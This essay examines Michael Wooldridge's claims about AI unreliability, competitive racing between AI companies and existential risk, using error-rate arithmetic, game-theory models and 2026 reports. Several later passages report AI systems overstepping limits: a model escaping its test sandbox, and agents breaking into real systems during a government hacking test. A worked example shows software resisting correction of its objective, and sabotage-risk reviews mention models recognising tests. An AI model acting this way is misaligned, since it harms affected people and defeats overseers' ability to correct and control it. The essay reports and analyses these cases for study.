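Mustoe quotes Wooldridge as saying that "LLMs are incapable of saying they don't know the answer to anything". Taken literally, this is false, but models do seem to say it too rarely. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. Anthropic's models answered but expressed doubt on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often models hedged when they were right, so a user can't tell from these figures whether doubt is a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

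Rabanser and colleagues looked at this more directly by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. They measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the stated confidence matches the success rate, so an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always says "70%" has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

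Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models had got worse. Someone deciding which answers to double-check needs discrimination, because an agent that reports 70% confidence every time doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. So saying that models have "no sense" of their limits overstates the case, but the practical problem Wooldridge complained about remains.

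### Does it have any contact with the world?

Hertford College's summary of the lecture calls the models "fundamentally disembodied", with no awareness of time or the state of the world. Mustoe quotes Wooldridge as saying that ChatGPT "doesn't understand that it is in a world that is changing".

This description fits a language model by itself, which receives text or pictures and produces more text, but it fits whole products less well. A company can send the model today's date with every question or connect it to a search engine. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested could browse the web and change a customer's booking. Whether this amounts to awareness is a question for philosophers, but preventing accidents depends on the system having correct and current information, which tools can often supply.

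Errors in reading a scene are harder to fix with tools. In 16% of the failed cases in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model made a mistake about an object that was partly hidden or overlapping another, such as keys bunched together on a ring. Wooldridge had called reading a scene the hard part of driving in his 2020 essay. The exam tested general-purpose models on still pictures, many of them AI-generated, so its error rates don't apply to the specialised systems in self-driving cars.

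### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

An agent may have to take a hundred steps to finish a job, so even a small chance of failure at each step matters. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

This calculation makes two assumptions that don't hold for real agents. It assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, and that any mistake makes the whole task fail because the agent never notices and corrects it.

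Checking makes a large difference. Suppose a checker looks at each step, catches some share of the mistakes and never rejects good work. Whenever it catches a mistake, the agent retries the step once, again with a 99% chance of success.

| Share of mistakes the checker catches | Chance that all 100 steps come out right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| All | 99% |

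Retrying helps this much only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and it would probably have failed on a seventh. A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent, running on the now old GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after an edit had failed.

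In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to fit a simple version of the model to real agents. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. An agent that finishes half of all ten-hour tasks would then finish 80% of tasks lasting a little over three hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. On this model, an impressive demonstration is weak evidence that anyone can rely on the system.

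Ord has since concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, which makes long tasks less hopeless than the simple sum suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion but casts doubt on it too. Some tasks are harder than others, and agents tend to fail the hard ones early. The tasks still running after an hour are therefore mostly the easier ones, so the failure rate would appear to fall even if it stayed constant within every task.

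### Answers that a computer can check

The best reply to Wooldridge comes from mathematics, where AI now writes proofs that a computer can check. Kelly and colleagues mention two results from autumn 2026: OpenAI's progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

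The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A program checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If an AI model writes a thousand bad proofs, the checker will reject them all, so the model's mistakes waste time and money but don't get into the result. The combination of model and checker is sound, but it isn't complete, because the model may never find a proof of something that is true. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians meant by it.

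This sort of checker is algorithmic intelligence in Wooldridge's sense, so he could take these results as support. A language model alone still offers no guarantee, since the guarantee here comes from old-fashioned logic. But his contrast between two kinds of AI looks less important once engineers can combine them. The combined system gives precise, reliable answers to some of the hardest well-defined problems ever posed. Checking also works on a small scale. If a model gives the famous answer (2, 2, 2) to the altered Olympiad problem, then since 4 does not equal 5, one line of arithmetic is enough to reject it.

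Outside mathematics, most checks are partial. Software tests, for example, cover only the situations that someone thought of. In 2023 Wooldridge suggested having one language model criticise another's work. That should catch some mistakes, but the models often share weaknesses, as when 15 of the 18 failed the spatial puzzle, and a critic with the same weakness would approve the wrong answer.

People can do the checking too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable working alone. They also note that aviation has a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An average score reveals little about failures that rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most of an agent's failures are harmless but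 a few are catastrophic, and that engineers should examine everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. For example, an agent might book the right flight but cancel somebody else's first.

For many of the uses that worry Wooldridge, nobody has a tool that can catch the AI's mistakes in time. A teenager who asks a chatbot about worrying symptoms can't run the reply through a proof checker like Lean, and a company may learn that an AI system's decision was bad only after losing money on it. A perfect checker for a self-driving car would have to detect whether there is a pedestrian in the road, and if engineers could build one, they would use it to control the brakes directly.

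## Why does he blame commercial competition?

Wooldridge thinks AI companies keep racing because each expects a rival to carry on if it stops. On this view, the people in charge may understand the dangers and still release products too early, because waiting alone would only hand customers to a competitor. Replacing them could fix a problem caused by carelessness, but if competition is the cause, their successors will soon feel the same pressure.

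### An idea from his own field

This is a natural thought for a specialist in multi-agent systems, where nobody controls all the agents. Engineers who check ordinary software ask whether it can reach a bad state, such as two trains on the same stretch of track. In *Rational Verification* (2016), Wooldridge and his colleagues asked whether a bad state will come about if every agent does the best it can for itself, given what the others are doing. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium. No agent can gain by changing course alone, but the outcome can be bad for all of them.

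Three months after the Hindenburg warning, Wooldridge (2026) published *Life Lessons from Game Theory*, which offers general readers 21 lessons with examples ranging from overfishing in the Atlantic to advertising wars between brands. His publisher, Hachette, presents the book as hopeful, saying that people too often see game theory as the science of conflict and greed when it also explains what makes cooperation possible. In *AI Expert Doesn't Worry About a Robot Takeover*, a reviewer for the newsletter Robots and Startups found the most hope in the book's treatment of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that selfish players produce a good result. So Wooldridge's complaint about the AI race doesn't mean he believes competition always ends badly.

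### Why each company rushes

The standard model of such a race is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new AI product and must decide whether to test it carefully or rush it out. The profit figures are invented.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
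|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. Rushing earns A one more in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

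A promise alone doesn't help, because A earns more by rushing even if it believes B's promise to be careful. But each company would welcome a rule that forced both to be careful, since that would raise its profit from 2 to 3. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while rushing out its own products.

### Why playing repeatedly can help

AI companies release products repeatedly, so each can punish a rival for rushing. Suppose two companies start out careful, and each plans to rush from then on if the other rushes even once. The company that rushes first gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but it loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3.

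Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the company cares about the future. Call the value of the next round d, as a fraction of the value of the present one. The losses from all later rounds then add up to

d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d).

This is at least 1, enough to cancel the gain, when d is one half or more. Two companies that value the next round at least half as much as the present one can therefore both stay careful out of self-interest. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because neither company gains by being careful alone, so both could also keep rushing forever.

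The result also depends on each company seeing what the other does. If B needs an extra round to discover that A has been cutting corners, A collects its extra profit twice before the punishment starts, and d has to be at least about 0.71. This is a practical problem because outsiders can't easily see how thoroughly an AI company tests its models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted every leading company to let independent evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

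Cooperation also breaks down if the companies expect the game to end soon. Nobody can punish a company after the final round, so it has no reason to be careful in that round. If everyone knows which round is last, the companies also have no reason to be careful in the round before it, and so on back to the first. AI companies have some reason to expect the game to end soon. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. If a company believes that a small lead could soon become permanent, it gives later rounds little weight, and d falls.

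### When every company pays for one company's disaster

A Hindenburg moment is distinctive because a company that rushes puts its rivals' money at risk as well as its own. The two-company game leaves this out.

Suppose there are five companies, again with invented figures. A rushed release earns its maker an extra 5 but adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each company 100. Multiplying the loss by its probability gives the maker an expected cost of 2, so it expects to come out 3 ahead. But the five companies together would lose 500, so their combined expected cost is 10, twice what the release earns.

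If all five rush, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 10%. Each company then accepts an expected loss of nearly 10 to earn 5. A company that stopped rushing would give up the 5 but reduce its expected loss by only about 2, because the other four could still cause a disaster.

Overfishing works in much the same way, because a boat's owner keeps all of an extra catch but shares the damage to fish stocks with everyone else. A single owner of all five AI companies would bear the full 10 and therefore hold back. Any company that stood to lose more than 250 in a disaster would also hold back. The firms with the least to lose are therefore the most tempted to take the risk, and a careful market leader can't protect itself from them by testing its own products.

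None of these sums includes harm to the people in the cars. If a disaster also harms the public, the expected harm from a rushed release is even greater, and the companies could all accept a level of risk that nobody else would.

### A formal model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a more general version of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and made these assumptions:

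- Each team has a level of capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. This is also the probability that its AI would turn out to be safe.
- Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
- If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If the winner's AI is unsafe, every team gets 0.

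When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller. If μ is 1 and two teams hate losing as much as they hate disaster (e = 1), both choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then decides the race more than cutting corners does.

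Oddly, the danger in the model can increase when everyone knows every team's capability. The leading team can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a team that knows it is barely ahead doesn't dare to slow down. With the same two hostile teams, the lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

In the race it hurts to know how close behind a rival is, but companies in the repeated game needed to know how careful their rivals were. Evaluators inside a company could report on its safety work without publishing how good its next model will be.

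The model fits Wooldridge's warning only in part. In the model, there is a single race with one winner, and an unsafe AI ruins everybody. The market for chatbots and driving software has many sellers and no end point, and the companies would survive a Hindenburg moment and could learn from it. But in both the model and the market, more competitors or a stronger dislike of losing can make careful people take more risks.

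### Can liability, reputation or regulation change the sums?

All these results depend on the payoffs, which courts, customers and governments can change. In the five-company example, if a court made the firm at fault pay for everyone's losses, that firm's expected cost would rise from 2 to 10, more than it could expect to gain by rushing the release.

In practice, liability would probably fall short of this. A company can't pay out more than it has. If the firm at fault were worth only 200, its expected cost would be at most 4, still less than the 5 it earns. Courts are also reluctant to compensate a firm for customers frightened off by somebody else's accident, which is the loss a Hindenburg moment would cause other firms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for keeping existing liability law and adding regulation to it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about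 AI and is often critical of Anthropic, agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

Reputation may work better, because customers can punish a company without going to court. If they avoid a firm that rushes, it might earn only 2.5 by rushing alone, so it would rather be careful as long as its rival is. Employees can have the same effect. Amodei wrote that when people chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Almost without fail, he wrote, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". But he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals, and he also wrote that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real".

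This objection partly conflicts with the airship comparison. Reputation restrains a careless company only if the public can tell it apart from the careful ones. After a Hindenburg moment, the public would no longer make that distinction, so a good record would help a company only in ordinary times.

Regulation is the most direct remedy. In the two-company game, a fine of 1.5 for every rushed release would make it better for a company to be careful, whatever its rival did. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 2. In practice, the regulator also has to be able to recognise inadequate testing, and a national regulator may have no power over a foreign rival.

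Ending competition is not an attractive remedy either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* pointed out that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it is fair. A monopoly would bear all the losses if it destroyed confidence in AI, but its customers would have nowhere else to go if it treated them badly.

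### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by rushing whatever its rivals do, so its expectations about them don't affect its choice. But Wooldridge's explanation depends on those expectations. If companies race *because* they think their rivals will, they may have a coordination problem, in which each would choose to be careful if it were confident that the others would be too.

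For example, in the version where rushing alone gives a company a bad reputation, the lone rusher gets 2.5 and its careful rival gets 1. Two careful companies still get 3 each and two rushing companies still get 2 each, so A does best by copying B. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will be careful, A gets 1 + 2p on average by being careful and 2 + 0.5p by rushing. Being careful is the better choice when p is more than two thirds. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful could therefore keep rushing for years because each suspects the other will rush.

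The difference matters because a coordination problem is much easier to solve. A credible announcement may be enough, without any punishment, because nobody wants to break an agreement that everyone else is keeping.

The AI companies' actions in September 2026 look a little like coordination. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within a day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". In a pure prisoner's dilemma, each company would instead use a rival's caution to get ahead. But giving evaluators desks and laptops is a small concession compared with holding back a product, and Musk's post committed xAI to nothing, so the companies may have been cooperating only where they had little to lose.

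Competition law can make it hard to go further, because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Constantin noted that the European Union cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

### Does any company slow down?

People inside the companies describe the pressure much as Wooldridge does. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control its pace.

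OpenAI slowed down alone the next month, which the one-round prisoner's dilemma, taken literally, predicts no company will ever do. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment used to test it. According to 刘 (Liu, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the pause applied to one kind of training and lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also added monitoring, which it estimated would add about a fifth to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

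OpenAI had reason to worry about its lead. Liu reported that investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Some people online suspected that safety was an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether they were right.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time "at a real competitive cost", according to its November essay. Altman had already said that slowing down would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, as reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. This is close to Wooldridge's concern, and it suggests that at least one company puts some value on the public trust it shares with its rivals.

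Anthropic's delay in November is a cleaner test, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) also reported that Anthropic would wait longer if it had not met its standards by then, was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

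Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another thought a fake pause was unlikely because an employee would probably expose it.

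The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay would make very little difference. Its median estimate, given in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland suspected this was slightly too low. Anthropic had not stopped its research, so it could keep improving its methods while the big training run was delayed.

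Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop better ones. Lifland expected more from this, estimating that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing from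 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

These forecasts rest on uncertain models, but in all of them the steps Anthropic took alone were small. Amodei has never offered to stop. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Wooldridge's explanation leaves out a motive that would apply even to a company that didn't care about money. A LessWrong commenter argued that if a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and only a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Every company can believe this about itself, though they can't all be right.

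Rivals reacted favorably in November but gave nothing up. The day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI should surpass people, arguing that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Lotz (2026) reported both essays in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* but mentioned no matching delay by any other company.

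Investors didn't punish Anthropic either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets make any delay unbearable.

So companies do slow down, even when they are behind and nothing has just gone wrong, which contradicts the simplest version of the race argument. So far they have slowed down for weeks at a time, without giving up their place. That is roughly what one would expect of companies that care about both safety and keeping up with rivals.

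The forecasts may understate how much these delays matter for Wooldridge's particular worry. A delay of two or three days makes no difference to someone who fears superintelligence, but six more weeks of testing might well catch a fault in a software update for cars. However, Anthropic delayed training a model, which doesn't by itself mean anyone will test the finished products for longer. The companies that put AI into cars, airlines and offices have their own rivals, and a pause at Anthropic doesn't reduce that pressure.

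## Why does he not put existential risk first, and is he right?

Wooldridge calls human extinction by AI implausible, though not impossible, and he thinks that talk about it takes attention away from harms that are already happening. Tests of AI models in 2026 have made it harder to defend calling extinction implausible than when he began doing so, and there is surprisingly little evidence that talk about extinction distracts from present harms. But he has good grounds for thinking that today's systems are far more likely to fail when people rely on them than to overthrow humanity.

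### Implausible, but not impossible

In October 2017 Wooldridge gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI alongside Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge wrote that he had wanted to "dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating". He said conscious machines were not imminent, "and indeed I see no path taking us there". His main concerns for the short to medium term were unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons.

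He later complained that nobody had given him a plausible scenario for extinction, and in 2025 he called the story of runaway machines "deeply implausible". In May 2026, according to Robots and Startups, he still thought that people who fear a robot takeover are worrying about the wrong thing. He came closest to calling a takeover impossible in 2023, when he said that a look inside ChatGPT would show that it wasn't going to take over, but he was talking about only that product.

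None of these statements includes a probability, which is needed to compare the risks. Suppose AI has a one in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 80,000 expected deaths, compared with 500 from a faulty self-driving car update that has a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people. Measured by expected deaths, a very unlikely danger can deserve more attention than the disasters Wooldridge warns about.

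Wooldridge could make two good replies. The first is that nobody knows whether the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the expected deaths fall to eight. The second is that priorities should also depend on how much good the effort does. A testing programme that halved the chance of the car disaster would save 250 expected lives. The same money spent on preventing extinction would save as many if it cut the risk by about 3 in 100 million, but nobody could ever tell whether it had. So someone could sensibly put the cars first without thinking extinction implausible.

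### The reasons he gives

Wooldridge's main argument is that there is no visible route from present systems to a takeover. Bi attributed Wooldridge's scepticism partly to his having lived through several cycles in which a breakthrough led to apocalyptic predictions and then to disappointment. Past false alarms are a reason to be cautious about new ones, but a weaker reason when the technology can do things it couldn't do before.

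Another reason he gave Evans is that there is no mind behind the screen. He said people who talk about what an AI system "wants" end up reading "far more into it than is actually there". But in the same interview he said of these models that "we don't understand exactly why they go wrong in certain ways". If nobody fully understands how a model fails, it is hard to argue that looking inside it rules out the danger.

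His remark about conscious machines has a different problem, which is that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, just as a chess program can win without enjoying chess. The fear of losing control also doesn't come only from *Frankenstein* and Hollywood. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) notes that Alan Turing warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually "take control".

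Wooldridge's research may also play a part, though this is an inference and not a reason he gives. Specialists in multi-agent systems have spent decades trying to build programs with explicit goals and plans. Someone who knows how hard that was may find it far-fetched that a system trained to predict text could develop dangerous goals nobody designed. But his field also studies bad outcomes that no single agent intended, so the same background could just as easily have made him more worried.

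### Stuart Russell's case

On the day of Wooldridge's lecture, *Fortune* published a much darker warning from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had given evidence to the Lords in 2023. Russell, who was at an AI summit in New Delhi, said that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He feared that AI systems might overpower their creators and leave civilisation as "collateral damage", though he treated extinction as the worst case rather than a forecast.

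Russell believes each of the companies' leaders wants to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would fire its chief executive. This is close to Wooldridge's account of the race, but the stakes in Russell's are far higher.

He had explained the danger more fully to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that people are building systems more powerful than themselves and expecting to keep power over them for ever. Developers give a system an objective and discover too late what they left out. His extreme example was a system that uses up all the oxygen in the atmosphere because nobody told it not to.

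The core of the case for existential risk is that a capable system would have a reason to stop people from correcting its objective when they notice a mistake in it. Suppose warehouse software scores a point for every parcel it sends. It is on course to send 1,000 this week, but many are going to the wrong address because its developers forgot to make the score depend on correct delivery. They plan to rewrite the scoring, after which the software will send only 800 parcels, all to the right address, which is 200 fewer points under the current scoring.

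Measured by the present score, the rewrite loses 200 points. Any action that blocks it and loses fewer than 200 points therefore leaves the score higher than the rewrite would. To block the rewrite, the software must foresee it, work out what it would do to the score, and have some way of interfering, but it doesn't need to fear death or dislike people. Russell's worry is about systems with all three abilities, none of which real warehouse software has.

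One proposed remedy is to leave a system unsure of what people want. Suppose its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead regardless, the average result is 8 − 4 = 4. If it lets a manager who knows which plans are good veto the bad ones, the average is 8, so the system does better by leaving the manager in charge. But if the manager also wrongly vetoes half of the good plans, the average drops back to 4 and the advantage disappears. So the remedy works only if the people in charge are fairly good judges of what the system is doing.

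Russell also described dangers that involve no single superior mind. Simple learning programs that set prices in a market have learned to keep them high together without exchanging messages. He suggested that systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might similarly make countries more hostile to each other over time, until there was a nuclear war that nobody could explain. This multi-agent scenario is speculative, but it doesn't depend on a machine that wants to take over.

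The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors reduce the argument that AI will cause human extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Wooldridge mainly disputes the first. Russell considers the first likely enough to plan for, and thinks better design might make the second false.

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that many people find rogue machines implausible and then wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. Nielsen sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. Wooldridge already accepts a mild version of this in his worry about the "Wild West". If the models in that scenario could help somebody design a biological weapon, that would be at least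 a start on the plausible scenario he was asking for, though most such attacks would fall well short of extinction.

### Can a language model have dangerous aims?

In 2023, experts disagreed less about language models than the headlines suggested. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, told the Lords he saw no strong existential risk from them. Russell said he wouldn't completely disagree about the models of the time. He called them "a piece of the puzzle" and thought the largest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world.

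He compared this with Go, in which the program AlphaGo could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot sends a command to its motors a thousand times a second, so looking 70 commands ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. People avoid this problem by planning in layers. Someone who decides to attend a committee meeting doesn't first decide which foot to move. Russell said that a machine that could plan like this would be far more useful and far more dangerous.

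Today's AI agents can do a version of this on computers by dividing a large job into smaller ones and carrying them out. Some have done harm in the process. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government hacking test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this and three earlier break-ins by its models partly on weak security. But the company also found faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

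This is misalignment on a small scale, as one would expect from Russell's argument. Breaking into another computer system was one of the "red lines" he had proposed to the Lords. Under his proposal, a system that crossed a red line would fail testing or, if already released, be recalled immediately.

The incidents are still a long way from a struggle for control. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined break-ins in which the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so the models may have treated real computers as part of the exercise. But the incidents do undermine Wooldridge's argument from the absence of a mind, because the break-ins happened whether or not the models had minds.

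The unreliability that Wooldridge complains about offers some protection against a takeover, which would presumably take many steps, because even small error rates add up over a long task. But a failed attempt could still do a lot of damage, and developers are trying hard to make their agents more reliable. If they succeed, the accidents Wooldridge fears should become rarer, but a misaligned agent would become better at whatever it was doing.

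### Low risk, but for how long?

The best recent evidence on the danger from misaligned models comes from Anthropic and its reviewers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed weaknesses in its own case, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

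METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

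Both sides can use this result. Wooldridge can point out that independent experts looked for a serious danger and concluded that the models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe. Russell can reply that a tiger cub, too, is safe only because it is weak. A system that is safe for that reason becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, whereas one that behaves well because of how its developers built it might continue to do so.

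Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

In November METR published a second review of the danger that AI might automate AI research, which bears directly on the singularity story. This time it had much wider access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

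An early warning doesn't mean that a singularity will follow, and research that AI speeds up could still run into obstacles that more intelligence doesn't remove. Even so, this is a possible path of the kind Wooldridge couldn't see in 2017.

Nobody can say with confidence how long the path is. Russell told the Lords in 2023 that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but couldn't say with certainty that it would take more than 20. Сизов (Syzov, 2026) reported in *Екзистенційні страхи формують дебати щодо штучного інтелекту* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Such figures are personal judgements, not measurements, but they show that some people who work closely with the technology find scenarios plausible that Wooldridge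 does not.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Wooldridge's complaint that existential risk crowds out other concerns about AI is now common. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term dangers seriously but objects when superintelligence gets outsized attention, because existing models already urgently need regulation.

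The complaint is obviously true of airtime, since a half-hour radio programme that spends twenty minutes on the *Terminator* has ten left for everything else, but it is less obviously true of money, research or law. Bi suggested to Wooldridge that existential risk gets the largest share of funding and talent, but offered no figures.

Russell's own evidence to the Lords is a counterexample. He put disinformation first among the immediate dangers, and his "number one and the easiest" recommendation for government was a ban on machines that pass themselves off as human. He also credited the March 2023 call for a pause with getting governments to pay attention. Warnings about the far future can evidently lead politicians to discuss present problems such as deepfakes.

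Wooldridge's 2015 grant is another counterexample. It came from people who feared for humanity's survival, yet most of the project concerned nearer dangers. The two concerns may still compete sometimes, but the claim that one generally drives out the other needs evidence, and Wooldridge has mostly just asserted it.

### When the companies give the warning

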